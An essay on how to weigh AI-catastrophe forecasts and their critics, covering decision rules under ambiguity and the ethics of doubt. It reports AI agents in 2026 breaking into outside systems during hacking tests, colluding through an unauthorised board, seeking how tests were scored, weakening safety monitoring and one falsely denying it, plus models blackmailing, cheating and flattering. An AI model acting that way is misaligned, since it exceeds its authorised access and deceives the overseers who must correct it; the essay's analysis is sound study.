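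Barnett and colleagues want a theory that also predicts something about weaker systems, so they aren't demanding a hostile superintelligence as proof. They write that millions of people use AI every day in situations its training never covered, and hardly anyone catches it plotting to kill them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that companies train chatbots to seem friendly, so a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its aims. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a co-worker who brings in homemade cookies is plotting to poison the office. That's possible, they argue, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

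A forum commenter signing as S.K. answered the essay point by point. One of the better replies is that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so even a model with hostile aims would have nothing to gain from trying. If that is right, the lack of plots is about equally likely whether or not the theory is true, as was the lack of a measured ozone loss in 1974. But Molina and Rowland's theory also implied that chlorine compounds should already be in the stratosphere, and balloon measurements soon confirmed this. Yudkowsky and Soares need a similar prediction that can be checked now.

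They offer six examples that they see as signs of alien drives, including models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on programming tasks and flattered users to an absurd degree. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and flattery are all very human. S.K. counters that several models have become fixated on spirals, which few humans do, and that human drives would not be very reassuring anyway, given what humans have done to one another. Since both sides can explain the examples and neither predicted them, the examples do little to show which theory is right.

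Barnett and colleagues argue that companies make AI safer the way engineers made cars and planes safer, by releasing products, noticing faults and fixing them. They say that this is how OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. They also reject the book's claim that developers will get only one try. They expect AI to spend a long time at intermediate stages where, like Microsoft, it is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but can't conquer the world, and people can still correct mistakes. S.K. answers with the story in *AI 2027*, where a company improves its AI through several generations and still ends up with a misaligned one, partly because researchers can no longer read its reasoning. A story isn't evidence, but this one illustrates that the method works only on faults that developers notice.

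The accusation fits some pessimists better than others. *AI 2027* made dated predictions, and its authors graded them, but most of the grades concern measures such as benchmark scores, revenue and data centres. A critic quoted on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the authors' own estimate, the help that AI gave to research had reached only 17% of what they had predicted. The reply was that revenue has since exceeded the scenario's prediction. Neither figure is evidence about what a misaligned system would do, so Barnett and colleagues have a point about that part of the forecast.

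### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during similar tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that they had dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt to hide what they had done.

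These incidents support one step of the pessimists' argument. Agents from two leading companies went beyond the limits their developers intended, and in OpenAI's case hundreds of them did so together. This is evidence against the view that models are simply becoming easier to control.

But the companies had asked these agents to hack, so the incidents are weaker evidence of what an agent would do when given ordinary work. The OpenAI agents were also looking for information about their score. This is close to reward hacking, where a model looks for ways to score well without doing the task as intended. Barnett and colleagues had named reward hacking in 2025 as one of the most plausible future risks. The companies learned of the break-ins and investigated them. In October, OpenAI announced that it would no longer train its leading models on the live internet, citing "significant risks", according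 to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Barnett and colleagues had said that companies would notice faults and change course in this way.

Suppose incidents like these had an 80% chance of happening by now if AI is heading for catastrophe, and a 40% chance if companies will keep such problems under control. The likelihood ratio is then 2, which would raise a listener's probability of catastrophe from 2% to 4%, or from 29% to 45%. If the 40% is changed to 60%, the listener who started at 29% should go up only to 35%. Neither camp published estimates like these before July, so each can now claim to have expected the incidents.

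The two sides could still agree on what to look for next. Barnett and colleagues' view would gain support if break-ins per agent fell as companies fixed the causes, and Yudkowsky's would if agents repeated the same behaviour after a fix or learned to hide it. ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had described two cases of agents weakening its safety monitoring, and that one of the agents had falsely denied it. More such cases could establish a trend, but two are too few.

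### Dates that moved later, then sooner

Forecasters have also kept changing their dates. While Daniel Kokotajlo was working on *AI 2027*, his median for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, moved back from 2027 to 2028, as Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Alexander's own date was later still, and he suggested reading the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder, an early step towards such an explosion, was late 2029. The AI Futures Project brought it forward to mid-2028 in its first update of 2026 and changed it only slightly in August.

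The large change came in November. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given the Superhuman AI Researcher an even chance of arriving before 2029. Three months later, Lifland and colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Their biggest single reason was METR's investigation of Anthropic, which took 11 weeks according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. METR found that Anthropic's combined score across many tests had been rising by about 29 points a year since October 2025, up from about 15, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR then guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the current speed-up. 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make the pace about 1.7 times the historical one. In August,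 even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had put the chance of such a large effect by November at less than 4%.

A result that a model gave such a low probability is a reason to doubt the model, but also to check the result. METR called the 80% a guess and stressed how uncertain it was. When it changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, its estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, AI would account for a gain of about 8%, and the main reason for the new dates would largely disappear. The forecasters have other methods that give similar dates, but a reader who can't see the evidence that Anthropic redacted should change their view less than the forecasters did.

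Sentinel, a forecasting group that watches for global catastrophes, made a similar change. In spring 2026 it mistakenly published 2039 as its median date for superintelligence. Its forecasters' individual medians were 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050, so the group's median was 2031. By November the group had moved to about 2028, as Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’*.

Forecasters ought to change their minds when they learn something, so large revisions alone don't make their dates worthless. A series of revisions that always go the same way is more worrying, because anyone who expects to move their date forward next month should move it now. The AI Futures Project does fairly well by this standard, since its dates moved later and then sooner. Ajeya Cotra has also erred in both directions. After her forecast of a 24-hour time horizon for the end of 2026 proved too low, she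 guessed in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) that the true figure would exceed 100 hours. Models were managing tasks of about a working week in November, so that guess now looks too high. Still, a group whose date can move by more than a year in three months shouldn't be very sure of the new one.

Larger panels have mostly had to revise their forecasts towards faster progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of the institute's panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, conducted between 20 April and 11 May. Respondents forecast the length of the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed,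 METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

The superforecasters seem to have learned from such surprises. Among people who had also answered in 2025, the superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did. They now expect AI to manage eight-hour tasks at the 80% level by 2028, two years before the experts do. But neither group's forecasts are close to the AI Futures Project's. Both groups give an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. The institute defines AGI as a system that beats nine out of ten professionals at almost all non-physical work, for at most five times the cost. That is arguably a lower bar than surpassing top experts at virtually everything, so the difference in definitions can't explain the gap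 of about twenty years. However, the panel answered six months before METR's report on Anthropic.

Forecasts about the later links have started to include dates too. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned in November that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. A 2027 without a takeover will count a good deal against him if he thinks the chance is 50%, but hardly at all if he thinks it is 5%. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. It also asked about smaller harms from AI and about losses from cybercrime, which people can check without waiting for a disaster on that scale.

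## What should one do when no forecast can be trusted?

A government that has to decide this year whether to guard against a catastrophe can't wait for forecasters to agree. It often doesn't need to, because many decisions depend only on whether the risk is above or below a certain level.

Suppose that a catastrophe would cost 100, and that a precaution costing 1.5 would halve the risk of it. (The unit could be one per cent of everything a country owns.) If the risk is p, the expected loss is 100p without the precaution and 1.5 + 50p with it. The precaution pays for itself if 50p is more than 1.5, so the break-even risk is 3%. More generally,

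break-even risk = cost of the precaution / (loss × share of the risk that it removes)

In the running example, the listener's credence was 29% after hearing the forecaster, and 13% or 4% after hearing a critic, depending on the objection. The precaution is worth buying at all three figures, but not at 2%, where the listener started. These objections therefore lower the listener's credence without changing what the listener should do.

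The size of the discount matters more when there are several precautions to choose from, because each has its own break-even point. Here each one halves the risk, and the listener considers it on its own:

| Cost of the precaution | Break-even risk | Credences that favour it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3% | 29%, 13%, 4% and 2% |
| 1.5 | 3% | 29%, 13% and 4% |
| 7.5 | 15% | 29% only |

In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median forecast was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The cheapest precaution is worth buying at either probability, so a government could buy it without deciding which group to believe.

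People often skip this step and just judge whether a probability sounds high or low. Narayanan and Kapoor mention in AI as Normal Technology that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her views as techno-optimistic because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They call that figure about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist, which implies about 0.015%. The precaution that costs 1.5 would save 7.5 if the chance were 15%, but less than 0.01 if it were 0.015%.

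The claim that the precaution halves the risk is also a forecast, and a critic can attack it. Suppose the listener thinks there is a 70% chance that the precaution halves the risk and a 30% chance that it backfires and raises the risk by half. On average, the precaution then removes only 20% of the risk, which raises the break-even point from 3% to 7.5%. A listener who puts the risk of catastrophe at 4% should no longer buy it.

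One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a related problem, which is that AI risk has no baseline. Astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid if nobody intervenes, then estimate how much a deflection mission would help. But companies make AI more capable and more controllable at the same time, and customers want both. A government therefore can't tell from a probability of doom alone what any particular policy would achieve. It needs two probabilities, one with the policy and one without it.

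### Bets with unknown odds

Someone who trusts no forecast may refuse to put any number into this calculation. Daniel Ellsberg, a military analyst, argued that such people can be reasonable. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. You win $100 if you bet on the colour of the ball that is drawn.

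Most people would rather bet on red, which wins one time in three, than on black, which could win anywhere from never to two times in three. But if they can bet on two colours at once, most prefer black and yellow to red and yellow. No probabilities fit both choices. The first choice implies that red is more likely than black, and the second implies the opposite, since yellow wins either way. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) write in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* that the usual explanation is that people prefer known chances.

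Ellsberg tried these bets on some of the leading theorists of his day. Several, including Leonard Savage, made the inconsistent choices and stuck to them after thinking it over, even though the choices violated Savage's own axioms.

The same preference can affect precautions. Imagine two dangers that would each cost 100. Everyone agrees that the first has a 2% chance of happening. The second has a chance somewhere between 0% and 4%, and the listener has no reason to favour either end of that range. If the listener uses the midpoint, both dangers have an expected cost of 2, so neither justifies a precaution that costs 2.5. Many people would still want the precaution against the second danger.

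### Rules that do without a single probability

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, worked out a rule that fits this preference. You list all the probabilities you consider credible, calculate the expected result of each option under every one of them, and choose the option whose worst expected result is best:

value of an option = the lowest expected utility it has under any probability on the list

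Utility here measures how good an outcome is, so in the example it is the loss with a minus sign. For the danger with a 0–4% chance, the worst case is 4%. Doing nothing then loses 4 on average and taking the precaution loses 1.5 + 2 = 3.5, so the listener should take the precaution. For the danger with a known 2% chance, doing nothing loses 2 and taking the precaution loses 2.5, so the listener shouldn't take it. The rule also explains the choices about the urn, because someone who follows it judges a bet on black as if the urn contained no black balls.

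Ellsberg had suggested a milder rule. You pick a best estimate, decide how confident you are in it on a scale from 0 to 1, and take a weighted average:

score = confidence × loss under the best estimate + (1 − confidence) × loss in the worst case

With a best estimate of 2%, the losses are 2 for doing nothing and 2.5 for the precaution. In the worst case they are 4 and 3.5. The two options score equally when confidence in the estimate is one half, so a listener who distrusts the estimate enough to put their confidence below that should take the precaution.

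A third rule comes from Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, and takes every credible probability into account. Suppose the listener thinks that the true chance is equally likely to be 0% or 4%. Doing nothing then has an expected loss of 0 or 4, and the precaution has one of 1.5 or 3.5. A listener who dislikes not knowing the odds gives extra weight to the larger losses before averaging them, for example by squaring them:

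- Doing nothing scores (0² + 4²) / 2 = 8.
- The precaution scores (1.5² + 3.5²) / 2 = 7.25, which is better.

If the listener raises the losses to the power of 1.5 instead of squaring them, the scores are 4 and about 4.2, and doing nothing is better. This rule is useful because it separates what people know from how they feel about uncertainty. Two people can agree that the chance is either 0% or 4% and still choose differently because one of them minds the uncertainty more.

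### Are worst-case rules too timid?

In the 1970s, the economist John Harsanyi objected to worst-case reasoning with the example of someone who has a dull job in New York and is offered a much better one in Chicago. Taking the new job means flying there, and the plane might crash, so a person who always avoids the worst possible outcome would have to turn it down. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule is less cautious because it uses only credible probabilities. If the chance of a crash is at most one in a million, the traveller can still go.

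But the rule depends only on the top of the range. A range of 0% to 4% and a range of 3.9% to 4% lead to the same decision, although the second is much more alarming. The rule can also make a critic's doubts support the precaution. Someone who says nobody can forecast the effects of AI has no obvious reason to stop the range at 2% instead of 10%, and any top figure above 3% favours the precaution.

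The critic can answer that the precaution has a worst case too. Restrictions on AI might delay medicines, or concentrate power in a few companies whose mistakes would then affect everyone. Suppose the precaution has between a 0% and a 1% chance of causing its own loss of 100. Its worst case rises from 3.5 to 4.5, above the 4 for doing nothing, so the rule now favors doing nothing. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes this objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle, arguing that they forbid every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries some risk. When such a principle seems to give people clear advice, they have usually considered the dangers on only one side.

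### Planning for many futures

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a more practical approach called robust decision making. Analysts start with a plan and simulate it in thousands of possible futures. They look for common features among the futures where the plan fails, then change it to cope with those futures and simulate it again. They don't need to agree on how likely each future is until late in the process, if at all.

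Lempert and colleagues asked whether the Port of Los Angeles should strengthen its facilities against an extreme rise in sea level when it next upgraded them. Strengthening deserved serious consideration at only one of the four facilities they examined, so taking extreme futures seriously doesn't always mean spending more.

For the running example, the analyst might compare three plans. The listener could do nothing, buy the precaution now, or spend 0.3 on preparations and the remaining 1.2 only if warning signs appear. Suppose for now that the signs appear in good time whenever the risk is 4% or more, and never when it is 2% or less. The expected losses are:

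| True risk | Do nothing | Buy the precaution now | Prepare and wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 2% | 2 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 4% | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 29% | 29 | 16 | 16 |

Preparing is never more than 0.3 worse than the best plan, while doing nothing can be 13 worse. But this depends on how often the warning signs come in time. If they come too late half the time, the loss from preparing at a 29% risk rises to almost 23, compared with 16 for acting immediately. Waiting should therefore appeal much more to people who expect AI to give plenty of warning than to people who, like Yudkowsky and Soares, expect developers to get only one try.

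*Radical Optionality*, a paper by the research institute LawAI, argues that governments will need years to build the capacity to govern transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. It concludes that they must begin before such systems exist. The argument assumes only a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, so a reader who rejects every specific arrival date can still accept it.

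The listener can calculate how much better evidence is worth. If the risk is equally likely to be 0% or 4%, the best choice is to do nothing, which loses 2 on average. Someone who could find out which figure was right would buy the precaution, for 3.5, only if the risk was 4%, and would lose 1.75 on average. Finding out is therefore worth up to 0.25. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments judge every AI policy partly by how much evidence it would produce. Their proposals include compulsory reporting of harmful incidents and more research into how criminals actually use AI.

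### When uncertainty raises the expected damage

Doubters often treat uncertainty as a reason to relax. In 2014 the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues argued that for climate change it is a reason to worry more, because damage grows faster than temperature. Suppose the damage is the square of the warming. A certain 3 degrees then costs 9. An even chance of 1 degree or 5 degrees still averages 3 degrees, but it costs (1 + 25)/2 = 13. The extra harm at 5 degrees is greater than the harm avoided at 1. In general,

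average of the squares = square of the average + variance

where the variance measures how widely the possibilities are spread. Here it is 4, which is the difference between 13 and 9.

The argument requires the average to stay the same. If the critic's doubts also lower the average, so that the listener expects 0 or 4 degrees, the expected damage is only 8. The argument also requires the damage to keep accelerating, which it can't do forever because it can't exceed the loss of everything.

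AI may be more like a danger with a threshold. Suppose a system does no harm below level 4 and 100 units of harm above it. Someone sure that it will reach level 3 would expect no harm. If they become less sure and think levels 1 and 5 equally likely, they should expect 50 units. Someone sure that it will reach level 5 would expect 100 units, but if they come to think levels 3 and 7 equally likely, they should also expect 50. Uncertainty should therefore worry people who think AI will stay just below the threshold and reassure people who think it will just pass it.

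Uncertainty about the probability does not change the break-even calculation. If the risk is equally likely to be 0% or 4%, the expected loss is the same as if it were known to be 2%.

### Losses without limit

In 2009, the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman showed that, under certain conditions, the expected loss from an uncertain catastrophe is infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem.

A simplified version shows how this can happen. Suppose that a loss of 100 has a 1% chance, and that each time the loss doubles, its chance halves. A loss of 200 then has a 0.5% chance, a loss of 400 a 0.25% chance, and so on. Each of these adds 1 to the expected loss, and the list never ends, so the total is infinite. A precaution that halved all the chances would be worth any price. If the chance instead fell to a quarter each time the loss doubled, the expected loss would be 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on,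 which adds up to 2. Halving the chances would then save only 1, so a precaution that costs 1.5 would not be worth buying.

A distribution like the first one, where probability falls only slowly as losses become more extreme, has a fat tail. Weitzman argued that climate change has one because scientists have too little data to tell how widely the possible outcomes vary, so they can't safely treat enormous warming as almost impossible. In his model, harm can also grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. In one standard formula, for instance, each halving of consumption doubles the harm.

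He did not conclude that the world should spend everything it has on the climate. He thought economists have to set some limit on how bad the worst outcome can be, and that their advice may depend mostly on where they set it. In the simplified version, if the list stops at a loss of 400, the precaution, which costs 1.5, exactly breaks even. If the list stops at 800, the precaution saves 2 and is worth buying. A reader who sees only the final recommendation can't tell how much it depended on where the list stopped.

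William Nordhaus, who had earlier criticised Forrester's world model, agreed that the choice of distribution matters but replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and harm grows without limit. If either condition fails, the expected loss is finite and economists can use ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The second condition is also hard to reconcile with the small risks of death that people accept in daily life, such as when they cross a road.

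Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar problem in arguments about AI that count all the people who might ever live, including simulated ones. If extinction is bad enough, preventing it is always everyone's top priority, however small the risk. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an eternity in heaven makes it rational to believe in God.

*Pascal's Mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) illustrates the difficulty. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring him a much larger reward the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, but he can't give the promise a probability of exactly zero, so the mugger keeps raising the reward until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

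Pascal could refuse the mugger in several ways. He could limit how much he values any reward, or believe the mugger less as the promises get bigger. He could also ignore all probabilities below some cut-off, but small risks can add up. If a thousand separate disasters each have a one in 100,000 chance, the chance of at least one happening is about 1%, and a rule that ignored each disaster would miss that risk.

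This objection works against a forecaster who admits that the chance of catastrophe is one in a billion and relies on the size of the stakes. It doesn't work against someone who claims 4%, or even 0.4%. Homeowners insure against fires that have less than a 1% chance of happening in a given year, and nobody considers that a case of Pascal's mugging. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to accept the arithmetic (1% of eight billion people is 80 million). They write that with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk would imply drastic policies, and that governments would have to consider stopping AI development. They object that nobody has good enough evidence for the 1%.

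### What a government owes the people it restricts

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, on political grounds, that governments in a liberal democracy shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. A private company may act on whatever forecast it likes. But a government that wants to ban the open release of AI models, which lets anyone download and run them, must justify the ban to the people who would lose out, and a forecast of a 10% chance of catastrophe is a weak justification.

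For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of evidence on people who call for restrictions, who have to answer the concern that their estimates are too high. They don't feel equally obliged to examine whether estimates might be too low, unless somebody uses a low estimate to justify a restriction. Policies that don't limit anyone's freedom, such as paying for research into defences, need less justification.

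A burden of proof is a rule about who may act, and it doesn't measure the risk. A court may acquit a defendant who is probably guilty, and the defendant's neighbours may still lock their doors. Someone could therefore accept Narayanan and Kapoor's principle and still hold a credence of 29%.

It also isn't obvious who should bear the burden of proof. Drug companies have to show that a medicine is safe before they sell it, because patients would otherwise bear the risk. People could also reasonably object to AI companies exposing them to a 3% chance of death without their consent. And governments have restricted companies before the evidence was complete, as they did with CFCs in 1987.

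Kapoor and Narayanan gave a more flexible account of the principle in May 2026, in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They argue that a restriction is harder to justify if it responds to harm that is only expected, falls on companies that did not cause the harm themselves, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. Such a restriction may still be right, but the more of these features it has, the stronger the case for it must be. Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. By this standard, the break-in should make it easier to justify rules about how companies test their agents, since the harm has happened and the company's own system caused it.

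Their strongest argument is that restrictions may not work. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to make, and stopping their spread has still taken decades of inspections, diplomacy and sometimes military force. AI has no equivalent material, its main techniques are public, and, they say, rivals can match the best models within months. If a restriction that costs 1.5 removes 5% of the risk instead of half, the break-even point rises from 3% to 30%, and even the listener who puts the risk at 29% should reject it. Governments could try to make the restriction more effective by controlling more research and releases, but that would also raise its cost.

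They also cite a cautionary example from the 1990s, when the US government tried to limit the spread of encryption software because criminals might use it. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Officials who had counted only the crimes the limits might prevent would have missed nearly all of the harm the limits could do.

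Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, over restrictions. They choose policies that help even if the risk from AI is negligible. Laboratories that make DNA to order could screen customers' requests, which would hinder terrorists whether or not they used AI. Governments could pay experts to look for security flaws in hospitals and power grids, and protect employees who report dangers. In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues still called resilience the most neglected defence. The Knight Institute essay concedes that the US government is bad at work that needs many agencies to cooperate, and that it has taken no concrete action even on measures that both camps support.

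The reader who asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could know that restrictions would increase the risk also replied to this proposal. That reader wrote that if nobody knows how large the risk is, policies should also be helpful on balance if it turns out to be high. A policy can pass the proposal's test and still help very little if the risk is high. Suppose that resilience prevents enough ordinary crime to justify its cost, and also removes a tenth of the risk of catastrophe. Everyone should want it, but if the risk is 29%, it leaves an expected loss of 26. Adding the precaution that costs 1.5 would reduce the total to less than 15. The precaution is worth adding whenever the risk is above about 3.3%, so the government still needs some idea of whether it is.

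Some of the policies that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend could also make a high risk worse. They want to encourage competition, partly through open models, and they admit this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They advise governments to pursue such policies cautiously and be ready to change course. This advice is sensible for a subsidy or a tax, which a government can withdraw, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

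## How can justified doubt be told from evasion?

Governments weighing a forecast must also weigh its critics, some of whom raise doubts mainly to delay a decision. The best-documented case is the American tobacco industry. In 1950, researchers published the first solid evidence that smoking damages health, according to *Social Studies of Science and denialism*. In December 1953, as *Conspiring to Fight Science* recounts, the heads of almost every major American cigarette company met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and agreed to fight that evidence through public relations.

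In 1969 someone at the cigarette company Brown & Williamson proposed advertisements to answer the health warnings about smoking. "Doubt is our product," the author explained, because it was the best way to compete with the facts the public had already heard. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* suggests the author may have been a marketing supervisor. According to a companion document, the campaign's first aim was to rid millions of people of the "false conviction" that smoking causes lung cancer. In a 1972 memo quoted in Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Institute*, Fred Panzer, a vice president of the industry's lobbying group, described a less ambitious strategy of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

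Panzer's version is easier to defend. Doctors can test the claim that cigarettes are safe, but a company can call the question unsettled after every new study. It never has to say how likely cigarettes are to kill, although smokers need some idea of that to decide whether to quit.

In the Los Angeles Times article *Seeds of doubt against climate science* (2010), the historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who wrote *Merchants of Doubt*, describe how the strategy spread. The physicist Frederick Seitz, who had directed medical research for a tobacco company, founded an institute in 1984 with fellow physicists Robert Jastrow and William Nierenberg to defend Ronald Reagan's plan for a missile shield. After the Cold War they turned to environmental issues, and blamed the sun for global warming and volcanoes for the Antarctic ozone hole. *The science of spin* lists similar campaigns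 over opioids, asbestos and brain injuries in American football.

These physicists weren't sceptical of every forecast. In 1987, four years before the Soviet Union broke up, Jastrow published an article titled "America has Five Years Left!", which warned that Soviet superiority would soon bring the West a crushing defeat.

### Motives

A doubt that serves the doubter's interests can still be correct. DuPont had a strong motive to attack the ozone models, but the models really were leaving something out. A motive matters mainly to people who can't check the objection themselves. The tobacco companies would have objected whether or not cigarettes caused cancer, so smokers could learn nothing from the mere fact that they objected.

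Suspect motives are also too easy to find. In an essay read out on the SSC Podcast (2019), Alexander points out that people could accuse him of conservative bias because he is a well-off straight white man, or of liberal bias because he is an atheist psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area. Bad faith can also be hard to spot. Oreskes and Conway write that the physicists saw their campaigns as a defence of freedom, so a reader who looked only for cynicism might have trusted them.

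### From "not proved" to "false"

Many evasions are arguments from ignorance, which Walton (1988), in *Burden of Proof*, describes as moving from not accepting a claim to accepting its opposite. Someone who isn't convinced that AI will cause a catastrophe makes this move if they conclude that it won't.

A lack of evidence is sometimes a reasonable basis for a conclusion or a decision. If the FBI investigates Bob thoroughly and finds no sign that he is a Soviet spy, it can tentatively conclude that he isn't one, because a thorough search would probably have found something. A criminal court acquits when the prosecution fails to prove its case, because the law treats convicting an innocent person as worse than freeing a guilty one. Walton also imagines Larry, who picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded and sensibly treats it as loaded.

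Larry doesn't know whether the gun is loaded, and he can't decide what to assume from that alone. He treats it as loaded because the opposite mistake could kill someone and being careful takes almost no effort. Similarly, a critic who says that nobody has proved AI dangerous could equally say that nobody has proved it safe. To conclude that it is safe, the critic needs a thorough search like the FBI's. To treat it as safe without such a search, the critic needs an argument about how bad each mistake would be, like the court's.

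Walton accepts that in some disputes one side has a thesis and the other only casts doubt on it. The whole burden of proof then falls on the side with the thesis. titotal took the doubting side when criticising the *AI 2027* model. Such critics don't have to offer a theory of their own, but they can't then claim to have shown that the danger is small.

### Would the critic doubt good news too?

In *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014), a post on his earlier blog Slate Star Codex, Alexander imagines Heraclitus, who taught that nobody can step into the same river twice, as a cattle thief in the Old West. When ranchers catch him, he says the cow has changed since they bought it and so is no longer theirs. Yet he expects the bank to return his money, when by his own theory he isn't the man who deposited it. Alexander calls this an isolated demand for rigor. He also describes an official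 who rejects one study after another in favour of the minimum wage, each time for a good reason, and then accepts a study of six restaurants in Ohio that weakly suggests the opposite.

Judging arguments by unequal standards can greatly change a credence. Suppose the listener who starts at 2% hears an argument for danger with a likelihood ratio of 20 and an equally strong argument for safety, with a ratio of 1/20. They end at 2% whether they trust both arguments or neither. Dismissing only the argument for danger leaves them at 0.1%, and dismissing only the argument for safety leaves them at 29%.

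One sign of evasion is doubting a forecast while holding one's own predictions to a lower standard. In *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* (Read the Sequences), Yudkowsky recalls a man who had learned how often experts are overconfident. The man said he therefore preferred to assume that things would go on as they always had, then launched into a complicated extrapolation of his own. Cowen did something similar when he called AI's long-term effects unforeseeable but still expected the good to outweigh the bad. By contrast, Alexander doesn't object to the doubts that Cosma Shalizi, a statistician and coauthor of *AI as Social Technology*, raised about the statistics behind IQ, because Shalizi is just as demanding about everything else.

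It also helps to try an objection on a question whose answer we know, as Alexander recommends in Slate Star Codex's *Proving Too Much* (2013). If someone says you can't be an atheist because nobody can disprove God's existence, you can answer that nobody can disprove Bigfoot's either. The example of July in Madrid works the same way against the claim that nobody can predict anything about a complex system. Readers of Alexander's post pointed out that the method relies on a comparison that may itself be bad, and that it shows an argument has a flaw without showing where.

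Demanding equal doubt of two claims can mislead when the evidence for one is stronger. An engineer can trust a calculation that a bridge will stand and distrust a forecast for 2060, because engineers have tested such calculations on thousands of bridges. An unfair critic may also be right. Every objection that Alexander's official made to the minimum-wage studies was sound, and would be even if he had accepted the restaurant study out of prejudice.

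### Which link fails, and what credence is left?

Yudkowsky once told an acquaintance that clever people are good at inventing arguments for what they already believe. The next time Yudkowsky said something the man disliked, the man accused him of being a sophisticated arguer, without pointing to any flaw in the argument. Yudkowsky calls this a "Fully General Counterargument". Anyone can use it against any argument, sound or unsound, so it should not change a listener's mind.

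A critic who says which step in the forecast fails gives other people something to check. But some good objections don't identify a step. A patent examiner, for example, can reject a perpetual motion machine without finding the part that doesn't work. It is also easy to name a step without having a sound objection to it. Seitz and his colleagues made a specific claim when they blamed volcanoes for the ozone hole, and they were wrong.

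The critic should also say how likely they still think the catastrophe is, since words like "speculative" could mean 0.01% or 20%. A range is enough for many purposes. If the critic says "between 1% and 10%", a government knows that it should buy a precaution that is worth its cost whenever the risk is above 0.3%. Critics who give policy advice have often implied a figure anyway. Anyone who accepts that a precaution costing 1.5 would halve the risk of losing 100, but advises against it because of its cost, must think the risk is below 3%.

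It is unreasonable to ask critics for their own probability of catastrophe when they have only pointed out a fault in a forecast. Ge, Bastani and Bastani gave no such probability when they questioned METR's exponential curve, and they didn't need one to make their point. A critic pressed for a number may also invent one, which is worse than giving none if readers mistake it for the result of a calculation.

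### What would change the critic's mind?

Alexander's official asked for stronger statistics, then for a controlled experiment, then for proof that nobody had hidden unfavourable results. To guard against such shifting demands, a reader can ask critics to say in advance what would persuade them. For example, if a critic said early in 2026 that they would worry once AI could do a week's work, METR's November results should have worried them. If they now ask for a month's work, they should explain why a week is no longer enough.

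Critics who demand new evidence may have a good reason, because a new study sometimes reveals a problem that nobody had thought of. Alexander sympathises with the official's early demands. Other critics can't name evidence that would persuade them because the decisive observation would come too late to be useful. Pessimists have the same difficulty, as Barnett and colleagues complained when they called stories of doom unfalsifiable.

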